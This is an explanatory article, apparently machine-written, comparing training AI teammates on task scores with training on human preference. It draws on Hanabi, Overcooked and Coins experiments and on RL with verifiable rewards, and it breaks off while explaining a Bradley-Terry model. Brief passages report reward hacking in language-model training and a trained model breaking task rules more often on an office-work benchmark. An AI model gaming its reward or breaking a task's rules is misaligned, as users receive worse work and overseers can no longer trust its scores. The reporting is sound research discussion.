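# Training AI for human preference rather than only for benchmark score

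## Why AI teammates are trained on a score

An AI teammate is a program that works with a person toward a shared result. It might play a cooperative game with someone, fix a bug in their code or draft a letter. Its developers need a way to tell whether one version is better than another, and most use a task score, which is a measure of success that a computer can calculate without human feedback. Examples include points in a game and the share of maths problems that a model gets right.

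The task score leaves out how people experience working with the system. Researchers study this with subjective measures, which are people's own reports of trust, comfort, enjoyment or satisfaction. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) point out in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* that two agents (programs that act on their own in some environment) can bring similar benefits by the usual metrics while the people who play with them strongly prefer one.

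McKee and colleagues measured which agents people prefer in two ways. Their game, Coins, puts two players in a small room where coins of two colours appear. Under the standard rules, a player who takes a coin of the other player's colour gains a point, and the other player loses two. In the first two of their three studies, people played one-minute rounds with four agents and said after every second round which of the last two partners they preferred. These answers are stated preferences. In the third study, each person played one round with one agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Points were worth money, so this choice had consequences, which makes it a revealed preference. Revealed preferences are less influenced by what participants think the experimenter hopes to hear.

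### How a program learns from a score

Most of the agents in this field are trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to increase a numerical reward. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which has run several experiments on AI teammates, the program tries out scenarios repeatedly and discovers for itself which actions yield the most reward. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), for instance, agents learned a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, dish it up and deliver it. Both chefs received a reward of 1 for each delivery. If one chef kept blocking the other's way, this affected the reward only to the extent that it slowed deliveries.

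The agent also needs a partner to practise with, and the easiest one to supply is a copy of itself. Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. Cross-play means testing it with partners it did not meet in training. The gap between the two is easiest to see in Hanabi, a card game in which the team stacks cards in order, each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and players can communicate only through a small set of hints. The team's score runs from 0 to 25. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested a reinforcement-learning agent called OBL4 that averaged 24.2 with a copy of itself and 23.9 with separately trained versions from the same algorithm. With a pool of unrelated programs, it averaged 13.5. Part of that drop is due to one program in the pool that plays at random, but unfamiliar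 partners are a problem even without it. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a research problem, learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired. A plausible reason is that each training run settles on its own meanings for hints, which an unfamiliar partner has no way of knowing.

A person is also a stranger in this sense, so cross-play with unrelated programs seems like an easier substitute for testing with people. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory called it the best available predictor of how cooperative AI would do with humans, but acknowledged that its link to human preference was still a hypothesis. Siu and colleagues later checked and found that self-play and cross-play scores were weak-to-moderate predictors.

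### Why the number dominates

The obvious reason to train AI teammates on a score is that games between agents are easier to run than games with people. Siu and colleagues ran 125 games for every pair of agents in each seating order, all on one 28-core machine. The human part of the project took 241 participants, and for lack of time the team narrowed the field to eight agents before it began. They note that even the score of a human-AI team, though as objective as any other, "does not scale well to AI training", because a person has to play the games.

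The score is also immediate and repeatable. The program receives its reward as soon as a soup is delivered, so it can adjust thousands of times before a survey could collect its first response. Another laboratory can run the same agent through the same games and expect the same average score, apart from chance variation.

Scores also make papers easier to compare. Researchers have reused Overcooked's five standard kitchen layouts since 2019, so a new agent's deliveries can be listed beside last year's. Subjective results are harder to compare. McKee's participants rated how "warm" and "intelligent" a partner seemed, while participants in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) rated whether the agent adapted to them, got in their way or was frustrating. Both sets of questions are reasonable, but no formula converts ratings from one into ratings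 from the other.

Ross Allen, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, said, "It's easier to work on AI that improves a very clean number." He contrasted this with the "mushier world of human preferences". His colleague Hosea Siu suggested, laughing, that staffing also plays a part, since AI teams tend to attract people who want to do maths and optimisation.

Training on a score is also a habit inherited from competitive games, which Siu and colleagues observe are the source of much of the reinforcement-learning literature. In these games, the agent is rewarded for outscoring an opponent. Winning is the whole aim of chess, the rules determine the result exactly, and the opponent's experience doesn't matter. Self-play suits this setting because a copy of the current agent is always a well-matched opponent. The agent's moves also don't need to make sense to people. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program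 AlphaGo played a move so odd that commentators took it for a mistake, but later analysis showed it to be excellent. Such a move would be much harder for a human teammate, who has to respond on the next turn, than for a commentator with time to analyse it. Researchers who carried these methods over to cooperative games replaced the win with a shared score and kept most of the approach otherwise unchanged.

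### What human play would cost

Could people simply take the place of the copies? *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) treats this as the ostensible solution and dismisses it in half a sentence, because AI developers rarely have that kind of access to players. The figures in the Coins experiments show how far out of reach it is. McKee and colleagues trained each agent for 50 million steps of self-play, a step being one tick of the game in which each player moves or stands still. In their human studies, 300 steps took one minute. So:

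50,000,000 steps ÷ 300 steps per minute ≈ 166,667 minutes ≈ 2,780 hours

One person working 40 hours a week would need about 70 weeks to train the agent by playing with it, and for much of that time the agent would not yet have learned the game. At the average of $19.46 an hour that participants earned in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, this would cost about $54,000. By comparison, that study used roughly 41 hours of human time, including the tutorial and questionnaires, with 73 participants and a median session of 34 minutes.

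Fifty million steps is modest compared with the 500 million used to train the Overcooked agents in *Controllable Complementarity*, which would take some 27,800 hours at the Coins pace. The researchers also searched for good settings and then repeated the training with five random seeds. A well-funded company could pay for one such run, but it could hardly pay for another every time an engineer changed a setting, and the calendar time would be a bigger problem than the money. One player would not be enough anyway, because the agent would learn to suit that player. Allen's estimate, given to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, was that direct human feedback would require "millions of hours and personalities".

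The calculation assumes a person at every step, which demands the most human effort. Developers of language assistants found a way to reduce that effort. People compare a limited sample of outputs, and a reward model learns from those comparisons to predict how people would judge the rest. This makes it practical to train on human judgement, but it also means that training once again optimizes a computable number. That number is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about.

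### Checked answers in language models

A large share of language model training still uses a task score, even though these models talk to people directly and are how most people meet AI. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, explains that developers no longer need a reward model for maths and code, because a program that checks whether the solution is correct is enough. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

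The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek gave a detailed account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code on test cases, and gave each answer a reward r, with a further reward for correct formatting. Each answer then received an "advantage", which set how strongly training made that kind of answer more or less likely:

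advantage = (r − average r of the 16) ÷ (standard deviation of r among the 16)

If four of the sixteen answers are right, and we ignore formatting, scoring right answers 1 and wrong ones 0 gives an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right answer therefore gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, without anyone having to read the reasoning. The run lasted 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. Human graders would have needed almost 89,000 hours to grade them at one minute each. Over the run, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

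DeepSeek avoided using reward models for maths and code partly because of cost, but also because of reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce outputs that earn a high reward without being any better. In the last stage of training the full R1 model, the team did use preference-based rewards for general requests, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, again because of reward hacking.

R1-Zero was hard to read, though, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language. The team kept this reward even though it slightly lowered performance, because people find the result more readable. This is a small example of a laboratory giving up task score for the reader's benefit. The intermediate checkpoints also show task performance and user preference changing separately, by larger amounts. During the reasoning-focused stage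 of training, the AIME result rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, while one of two benchmarks meant to track user preference rose by about 6 points and the other fell by about 4. During the final stage, which included preference rewards, those two benchmarks gained 25 and 17 points and AIME gained less than 2. I would not put too much weight on the final-stage figures.

DeepSeek's preference pairs came from the judgments of another language model. The team prompted that model in the format of one of the two benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from training suited to that benchmark.

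Reports from the chip maker NVIDIA show how widely the method was used by 2026. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning, with verifiable rewards first and human feedback last. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of verifiable rewards that covers office work, safety and ordinary chat as well as maths and code. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes both models as still having such a stage.

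Chat has no answer key, so extending the method to open-ended work takes some ingenuity. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) call training on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage now. They work at Surge AI, which built the datasets they tested. A rubric is an expert's list of things a good answer must do, and a language model marks each item as met or not. Two of their five training sets used the reward (c + 0.5a) ÷ 1.5, where c is the share of items met and a is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets nine of ten items earns 0.6, and one that meets all ten earns 1. Once experts have written the list, the language model can score answers without a person.

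Training can worsen behavior that the reward doesn't measure. After training on questions about PDF documents, the model's pass rate rose by 8 percentage points on AutomationBench, a test of office work with software tools. However, it also broke at least one of a task's rules in 40.0% of cases, up from 34.7%. Another version was trained with a reward that dropped to zero or below if it made forbidden changes, and it broke rules less often than before training.

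### The case for the score

Human raters get tired, have moods and respond to flattery, whereas a test suite returns the same result for the same code, whatever message comes with it. That makes the score harder to game than a person's approval, though not impossible. McKee and colleagues, who favour measuring preference, concede in a footnote that preference would carry its own risk as a training target, since a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

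In many tasks, people want a correct result. Someone with a broken program wants it to run, and a model whose fix passes every hidden test has probably served them well, whatever they thought of its tone. Score is also related to preference in games. In the Coins studies, the better participants scored with one agent relative to another, the more they tended to prefer it, though their impressions of the agents predicted their preference better than their scores did.

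A benchmark can give a consistent score that is wrong, and rerunning it won't reveal the error. AI agents audited one of the document benchmarks that Mehta and Chen used and judged 49 rubric items to be broken. After those were removed and some others clarified, the trained model's score rose from 24.2% to 31.0%. There is also some work for which no dependable checker exists. *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as the example, and a good teammate's manner seems at least as hard to test.

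Using the score for teammates therefore also depends on the assumption that people will like the partner they do well with. Allen's group expected Hanabi players to prefer the stronger AI because, as he told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, "generally we'll like something better if we do well." In their 2021 experiment, the players preferred the other AI.

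## Blind comparisons of AI teammates in games

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* describes a 2021 experiment in which Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 adults play with two programs without telling them which was which. One program followed hand-written rules, and the other had learned by reinforcement learning. Hiding the identities matters because people who know that one partner is a modern learning system may judge it by its reputation instead of its play. The researchers expected the learned agent to score higher and players to prefer it.

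### How Hanabi works

The two-player game uses 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one pile per colour, from 1 up to 5. The score is the sum of the top cards, so five finished piles give the maximum of 25. Each player holds five cards that only the partner can see.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A played card joins its pile if it is the next number needed. Otherwise, the team loses the card and one of its three bomb tokens. A hint uses one of eight hint tokens and points out every card in the partner's hand of a chosen colour or number. Discarding a card or playing a 5 restores a hint token. The game ends when the team finishes all five piles, when it loses its third bomb token, or when each player has taken one more turn after the deck runs out.

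Eight tokens are too few to describe a whole hand, so players read intentions into hints. Suppose the red pile stands at 1, the other piles are empty, and someone points to a single card and says "two". The hint doesn't give the colour, so the card could be a blue 2 that nobody can use yet. An experienced player would reason that the partner wouldn't use a token on a useless card, and would play the 2. Mistaken discards can do permanent harm, because each colour has only one 5 and the team can't finish that pile once it is gone.

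### Two partners, 29 players

The rule-based agent was SmartBot, written by the programmer Arthur O'Dwyer. Siu and colleagues note in their later study that its rules include common human conventions. It averaged 23.0 points when playing with a copy of itself, the best of any rule-based program at the time. The learned agent was trained with a method called Other-Play. Unlike SmartBot, it was designed to play with unfamiliar partners, and it had the best published scores at doing so.

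After a practice game, each participant played three games with one agent and three with the other. The order varied because people improve as they play. After every game, participants rated twelve statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions," from 1 to 7. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents directly. Sessions took place over video and lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours. The highest scorer received a $50 gift card on top of the usual $10, which gave participants some reason to care about points.

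Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but the average answer favoured SmartBot by a statistically significant margin on seven of the eight comparison questions. These covered which agent people preferred, trusted, understood and found reliable, and which they thought was the better Hanabi player. Answers were split only on mental workload. The comments suggest this was because some people had given up on working with the learned agent and so found it undemanding. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

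Siu and colleagues classed the 19 people who rated their own experience above 5 out of 7 as experts and the other 10 as novices. The labels are relative, since a novice could have answered 5, which means mild agreement with "I am experienced in Hanabi". The two groups rated SmartBot about the same, but the experts rated the learned agent lower than the novices did on teamwork, comfort, how well the team was playing, and whether player and agent understood each other. On all of these except how well the team was playing, the gap exceeded one standard deviation, which is large by the usual conventions.

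The researchers' explanation is that experts save effort by recognising familiar situations, and an unpredictable partner makes that knowledge useless. They note in support that experience correlated significantly with score in SmartBot games but not in games with the learned agent. This is weak evidence, because the two correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and one falling just short of significance doesn't show that they differ.

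The most striking evidence comes from individuals. Three players reached 24 in a game with the learned agent, one of them twice, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. The player with the highest total over all six games also scored better with the learned agent and also preferred SmartBot:

| Player | First partner | Total with learned agent (of 75) | Total with SmartBot (of 75) | Preference (7 = strongly SmartBot) |
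| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Learned agent | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 19 | SmartBot | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | Learned agent | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 2 | Learned agent | 68 | 54 | 6 |

Scores tended to rise in the second set of games. Three of these four played with the learned agent first, so practice can't explain why those three scored higher with it. A player who doubled their score with one partner but strongly preferred the other must have been judging the partners on something besides points.

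### How Other-Play trains an agent

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play in 2020 to deal with the private conventions that self-play produces. They explain the idea with a toy game. Two players who can't talk each pull one of ten levers, and they earn something only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent that practises with its own copy will settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time. Pair it with an agent from another training run, which settled on one of the nine independently, and they match one time in nine:

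expected reward = 1/9 × 1 ≈ 0.11

Both players would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Other-Play trains an agent to find this solution by randomly relabelling the nine equivalent levers for one of the two players. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" then can't rely on matching its partner, whose lever 3 may be a different lever.

Colours in Hanabi are interchangeable in the same way. The rules treat red and blue identically, so a convention such as "a red hint means discard your oldest card" is arbitrary. Other-Play renames the colours at random for one player, and training maximises the average score over these renamings:

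average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

Here π is the agent's strategy, φ is one of the 120 ways of renaming five colours, φ(π) is the same strategy with its colours renamed, and J is the expected score of the pair. Ordinary self-play maximises only J(π, π).

Hu's group reported that Other-Play raised the learning system's average score from 21.1 to 22.5 with separately trained partners, and from 9.2 to 15.8 with people. The human scores are rough because they came from a small group who played only one game with each agent, using two shuffles of the deck. But given the improvement, Siu and colleagues still had good reason to expect that people would get on with this agent.

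Its hints and discards remained hard to read because renaming colours removes only conventions that depend on which colour a player names, and the conventions that remain can differ from the ones people use. Hu's group found that some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. Renaming colours doesn't remove this convention because it works the same for every colour. A human player usually takes a colour hint as information about the cards it points to, so an agent that takes it as an instruction to discard something else will seem to have ignored the hint. Siu and colleagues don't establish that the agent they tested used this convention, but a mismatch of this kind fits the complaint about information being thrown away.

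The method also assumes that the partner has prepared for strangers in the same way, but people learn Hanabi by agreeing on conventions before they start and going over the game afterwards. Three games with a silent partner give them little chance to do either.

### What a sample of 29 can establish

The abstract of the 2021 paper reports "no statistical difference in the game score", and its conclusion goes a step further by calling the scores similar. A non-significant result can mean that two agents are equal or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how small a difference it could have detected. Among the 29 players, the ten with the largest gaps between their two totals had gaps of 17 to 57 points. So about a third of players differed by 17 points or more over three games. If the gaps follow a bell curve centred near zero,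 their standard deviation is around 18 points, or 6 points per game. The uncertainty in the average is then:

standard error = 6 ÷ √29 ≈ 1.1 points per game

95% margin ≈ 2.05 × 1.1 ≈ 2.3 points per game

The experiment could therefore have missed an average advantage of two points for either agent, which is a meaningful gap in Hanabi. Pairs of people on the website Hanab.live average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, and the best average for a rule-based agent with human partners was 15. An experiment with the same spread in scores would need about 140 players to show that two agents score within one point of each other.

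If the hidden difference slightly favored the learned agent, people preferred the weaker partner, which makes the finding stronger. If it favored SmartBot, points might explain part of SmartBot's appeal, but they can't explain all of it, given the four players in the table.

The number of agents is a bigger limitation. The experiment compared one learned agent with one rule-based agent, and they differed in much more than whether they were learned. SmartBot's rules contain human conventions, and a rule-based program without them might have annoyed people just as much. Learned agents also vary in how they are trained. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played Hanabi with a learned agent called Rainbow, which had trained with a rule-based agent called Piers. An agent trained that way may pick up quite different habits from one trained only with a relabelled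 copy of itself. The 2021 result shows that a leading agent trained specifically for unfamiliar partners can match a rival's score, as far as anyone could tell, while people clearly like it less, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces bad teammates.

The preference for SmartBot is also an average across the group, so some participants may not have shared it. The tests check whether the average answer to each question differs from the neutral midpoint, which can happen even if several people answered on the other side of it.

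### Overcooked and the case of two equal scorers

Hanabi is unusual because almost everything depends on interpreting a few signals. In Overcooked, the human player can see everything, and the difficulty is sharing a small space. Two chefs move around a kitchen laid out as a grid, and each can hold only one item at a time. In one layout, the chefs walk around a ring and block each other unless they go in the same direction. In another, a counter divides them, so one has to pass ingredients and dishes across while the other cooks and delivers.

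Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a tomato-soup version to compare agents that differed only in whom they had practised with:

- The self-play agent practised with itself.
- The population-play agent belonged to a group of 32 that learned together in random pairs.
- The behavioural-cloning agent practised with a model that imitated recorded human games.
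- The fictitious co-play agent practised with 32 self-play agents from separate training runs. The team kept three frozen copies of each, from the start, middle and end of training.

Fictitious co-play was the team's own method. The separate runs supply partners with different habits, and the early copies supply partners who play badly, as many people do at first. The copies are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them. When the agent was trained without the early copies, its average with a program that imitates human play fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7.

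The team then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games across five kitchens, with a changing series of partners, and earned 10 cents per dish. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. The comparisons with the main rivals came out as follows:

| Comparison | Deliveries with people | Stated preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
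| Fictitious co-play and self-play | Fictitious co-play higher (p < 0.001) | Fictitious co-play (p < 0.001) |
| Fictitious co-play and population play | Fictitious co-play higher (p < 0.001) | Fictitious co-play (p = 0.011) |
| Fictitious co-play and behavioural cloning | Fictitious co-play higher (p < 0.001) | Fictitious co-play (p = 0.047) |
| Behavioural cloning and population play | No significant difference | Behavioural cloning (p = 0.003) |

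Fictitious co-play, the agent that delivered the most soups overall, was also the one people liked best. But in the divided kitchen and in one where each chef has a separate room, participants sometimes preferred another partner, even though fictitious co-play delivered at least as many soups there.

The last two rows fit less well with the idea that people simply like the partner they do well with. Fictitious co-play clearly outscored the behavioural-cloning agent, but the evidence that people preferred it only just reached significance. The scores of the behavioural-cloning and population-play agents did not differ significantly, yet the evidence that people preferred one over the other was stronger. Small samples are less of a concern here than in Hanabi, because more than 100 people played many short games, which was enough to detect modest differences. Fictitious co-play also outscored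 both agents by almost the same margin relative to the statistical noise (t = 7.8 and t = 8.2), so the true scores of those two agents were probably close.

Strouse and colleagues don't explain this preference, but their movement data may offer a clue. People stood still for much of the game. The population-play agent had practised with partners that rarely stood still, whereas the behavioural-cloning agent had practised with an imitation of people. One participant remarked that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck until the participant moved. An agent that gets stuck may still deliver a respectable number of soups if its human partner adapts.

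### Partners that predict what people will do

Two experiments from 2026 tested agents that try to anticipate their partner. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, used a burrito-making game related to Overcooked in which each player sees only a small area around their own character, so a partner can move out of view. The team's agent, PIP, continually estimates where the unseen partner is, what they will do in the next few steps and what they tend to do in general. The simulator supplies the true answers during training, but in actual play the agent has only its own view. Removing these estimates lowered its average reward with simulated partners from 249.0 to 181.6 in the most open kitchen.

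In the human test, 66 participants played one two-minute game with each of three partners, in random order and without learning which was which. The other two agents, GAMMA and GOAT, had also trained with artificially generated partners, but without PIP's estimates. Participants filled in a survey after each game and ranked the three partners at the end:

| Agent | Average reward | Ranked first by | Overall rating (1 to 7) |
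| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIP | 476.0 | 48 people | 5.27 |
| GOAT | 370.4 | 8 people | 3.18 |
| GAMMA | 355.7 | 10 people | 3.45 |

PIP beat each rival significantly on reward, ranking and all six groups of survey questions, which included predictability and adaptability. This is the clearest agreement between score and preference in any of these experiments. In the lower two rows, GOAT earned slightly more reward than GAMMA, but participants rated it lower in all six groups. This should not be counted as another case of people preferring the weaker partner, because Yang and colleagues tested only PIP's differences from each rival, and the 15-point reward gap between GOAT and GAMMA is smaller than the standard error of either average. The result does suggest that close scores are little help in predicting which agent people will like.

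Two features of the design may have made participants' preferences follow the score more closely. The screen showed the current score throughout, so participants knew how well each game was going before they rated it. They also had only two minutes with each partner, which is enough to notice an agent that gets in the way but not to learn an unfamiliar style. Because the results are averages for each agent, they don't show whether the 18 people who ranked another partner first had earned more with that partner or, like the Hanabi players, preferred it despite earning less.

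*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes the second experiment, in which 73 people played Overcooked with six agents in two kitchens. One agent, CECP, had trained with varied partners in thousands of computer-generated kitchens. It had also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, and doing this well requires anticipating some of what the partner will do. The researchers left the two test kitchens out of CECP's training, but four of the other five agents had trained in them, including one that used fictitious co-play, the method players had preferred in 2021. CECP still earned the highest average reward. Participants also rated it as better at adapting to them, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

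People may have been responding partly to how CECP adapted to its partner's skill. The researchers could estimate that skill from CECP's internal activity, and the estimate loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience people reported. With simulated partners, CECP also changed its behaviour according to their skill. In one situation, it usually put its onion in the nearest pot and left a well-trained partner to fill the other. With a beginner, it tended to finish filling the other pot itself so that at least one soup would start cooking. This agrees with the high ratings for adaptability, although ratings for adaptability or frustration are weaker evidence than a choice between partners.

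### When score and preference agree

Across these games, score and human preference agree best when one agent is well ahead on points because of behaviour its partner can see and benefit from. In a kitchen game, an agent that steps aside or takes the job nobody is doing delivers more soup and is pleasant to work with. An agent that blocks a doorway reduces the number of soups delivered and annoys its partner. Training for a higher score with varied partners will therefore tend to produce an agent people like, even though the reward doesn't include their preferences.

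Score and human preference can diverge more easily in Hanabi. A team can reach 24 points even when one player doesn't understand the other's moves. The score counts the cards on the piles, so a partner who seems to waste useful information doesn't affect it as long as the cards still get played. The people who minded most were those who knew how a partner should respond to their hints.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it, because the games differ in other ways. The Hanabi study also compared a learned agent with hand-written rules, while the kitchen studies compared learned agents with one another. If Strouse and colleagues had included a well-made rule-based chef, players might have preferred it. The kitchen studies also came from teams testing agents they had built. Such teams have an incentive to publish when their agent wins on both score and preference,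 so the published record may make agreement between the two look more common than it is. Siu and colleagues built neither of the agents they tested, and their result contradicted their prediction.

Comparing two or three agents at a time also can't show which of an agent's many traits people are reacting to. That requires a wider range of partners, which Siu and colleagues aimed to provide in their later Hanabi study with 241 people.

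## Experiments on what people's preferences respond to

Researchers can investigate why people prefer a partner by changing one aspect of an agent's behaviour and seeing whether preferences change. McKee and colleagues did this in their Coins experiments with 501 people. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, did it with 287 people and a game about catching moving targets. Researchers can also measure many aspects of how existing agents play and check which measurements correlate with people's ratings, as Siu and colleagues did in their 2025 Hanabi study with 241 people and eight agents. This second method covers more kinds of behaviour, but the agents differ in many ways at once, so it is harder to tell which difference people are reacting to.

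### Whose interests the partner serves

In Hanabi the team shares one score, so a partner can play badly but can't gain points by making you lose them. In Coins a player can gain one point by making the other player lose two, so a partner can treat you well or badly. McKee and colleagues used Coins to study two traits that psychologists have found people judge quickly when they meet someone new. Warmth is whether the other person's goals fit with yours, and competence is whether they can achieve their goals.

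The researchers varied warmth through the reward used in training. Each agent learned to maximise

U = (own points × cos θ) + (other player's points × sin θ)

where the angle θ sets how much the other player's points count. At 0° the agent is selfish, because cos θ is 1 and sin θ is 0. At 45° it is prosocial, because both players' points get a weight of about 0.71. Taking the other player's coin is then worth 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × (−2) = −0.71, so training discourages it. The selfish agents learned to take every coin they could reach. When two of them played together, their combined score stayed near zero, because each matching coin added a point to the total and each mismatching coin removed one. The prosocial agents learned to leave the other player's coins alone.

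To vary competence, the researchers made one selfish agent and one prosocial agent clumsy by replacing about half of their moves with random ones. After each round, participants rated how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" their partner was on five-point scales, and the researchers combined these into one rating for warmth and one for competence. In the first study, the prosocial agents averaged 2.52 for warmth and the selfish ones 0.75. Agents without the random moves averaged 2.53 for competence and the clumsy ones 2.00. Participants' written comments were surprisingly emotional for one-minute rounds with coloured squares. One participant wanted to download the game's code and erase a selfish agent from it, while others felt guilty about taking coins from a prosocial one.

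The researchers then compared three ways of predicting preference. One used the participant's own score, another used only the identity of the agents, and the last used the participant's ratings of warmth and competence. The figures show R², the share of variation in preference that each model accounts for:

| Study | Preference | Participant's score | Agents' identity | Perceived warmth and competence |
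| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (101 people) | Stated | 0.363 | 0.362 | 0.436 |
| 2 (99 people) | Stated | 0.214 | 0.403 | 0.496 |
| 3 (301 people) | Chose to play on or alone | 0.101 | 0.188 | 0.242 |

Study 3 used a different version of R², so its figures are not comparable with those in the rows above. Within each study, perceptions predicted preference best, and nearly all of their advantage came from warmth. One extra point of warmth relative to the other agent multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 2.23 in Study 1 and by 2.63 in Study 2.

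Score also had a significant effect in every study, though a smaller one than warmth, when warmth, competence and score were put on a common scale and included in the same model. Its influence may also have depended on the display. Participants saw the last three coin pickups but no running total, so they had only a rough idea of how well they were doing, unlike the players in Yang and colleagues' burrito game.

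Score predicted preference less well in Study 2 than in Study 1. In Study 2, the researchers added two points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points, because people react more strongly to losses than to gains. Perhaps score matters more when a partner can lower it. But participants also earned only 2 cents per point, down from 10 cents in Study 1, which could have made them care less about points.

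### Choosing to play on or alone

In Study 3, participants rated a randomly assigned agent, then chose whether to keep playing with it or play alone. Biologists and behavioural economists have long used this kind of partner choice, and McKee and colleagues regard it as a stand-in for deciding whether to adopt an AI system at all.

Warmth predicted this choice about as strongly as it had predicted stated preference. Each extra point multiplied the odds of playing on by 2.10. If people who gave a certain warmth rating had a 50% chance of staying with their partner, for example, those who gave a rating one point higher would have a chance of

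2.10 ÷ (1 + 2.10) ≈ 68%

People may still have stayed with a warm partner for the money. Under the revised rules, a partner who took a coin of its own colour earned the participant two points, and the prosocial agents did this reliably. Warmth still predicted the choice when the researchers included the participant's score in the model, which suggests that money was not the only reason. But the score from one minute of play only roughly predicts earnings in the next. Participants who noticed that the agent left their coins alone could have expected to earn more with it, and their warmth ratings would then partly reflect that expectation.

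Random assignment shows that the agents' behaviour caused some of the difference in choices, but not whether people stayed because they found the agent warm, because they had earned more, or both. Partner choice also compares each agent only with having no partner, so someone who chooses to keep playing might still have preferred another agent.

### Why competence counted against a partner

With perceived warmth held constant, participants in the first two Coins studies preferred the agent they considered less competent. Each extra point of perceived competence lowered the odds of preferring an agent by about a fifth (odds ratios of 0.78 in Study 1 and 0.81 in Study 2). McKee and colleagues did not expect this result and left its explanation to later research.

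The rules of the game may explain this. A skilled selfish partner takes a participant's coins efficiently, while a clumsy one misses many of them, and participants preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled one. However, competence still had a small negative effect when the model included the participant's score, which should reflect most of those losses. People may also have found a clumsy opponent less threatening or felt some sympathy for it. One person described a partner that "moved so erratically" and said they felt bad about taking its coins.

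The effect disappeared when people chose whether to play on (p = 0.88). The paper's main text reports that competence still mattered in that study once score was in the model, but its appendix shows no significant effect (p = 0.44). So there is little reason to think people avoid competent partners when the choice affects their pay. When both players want the same thing, a partner's skill should help, so disliking it would make less sense. In Mayer's target game, where players share a score, there was no clear evidence that perceived competence affected choices in either direction.

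### Leaving room for the other player

In that game, a person and an agent move around a circular arena and catch targets worth up to 15 points before the targets drift out of it. When the person clicks on a target, their character travels to the best point to intercept it. A target disappears once either player catches it. The aim is a high team score, although the screen also shows each player's contribution. The arena held at most 5 targets in some rounds and 15 in others. With 5, the players easily end up chasing the same one.

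All five agents used the same basic planner, which considered sequences of up to three targets and chose the one worth the most points. Mayer and colleagues then changed what the planner took into account:

- Ignorant planned as if it were alone and had no information about what the person had clicked.
- Omit left out the target the person was heading for, along with any the person would catch on the way.
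- Divide did the same and also stayed out of the person's half of the arena.
- Delay worked like Omit but paused before choosing each new target, for about as long as the person had recently taken.
- Bottom-Feeder worked like Omit but went for the least valuable targets.

Each participant played three-minute rounds with two of the agents, then said which they preferred. They met the same pair at both target limits, but under different names and colours, so most would have assumed they were playing with four different agents. The percentages show how often people chose each agent over whichever other one they had met:

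| Agent | Up to 5 targets | Up to 15 targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |

The comparison between Ignorant and Omit is particularly useful because they differ only in whether the planner takes the person's intended target into account. People who tried both chose Omit 82% of the time with few targets and 71% with many. About 29 people tried each pair of agents, so these percentages are rough, but the preference is large and in the same direction in both conditions. One participant liked an agent because it "seemed to just let me get any of the targets that I wanted".

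To identify which parts of the experience mattered, Mayer and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model. This gives each agent a utility score U and sets the chance of choosing X over Y by the difference between their scores:

ln(chance of choosing X ÷ chance of choosing Y) = U(X) − U(Y)

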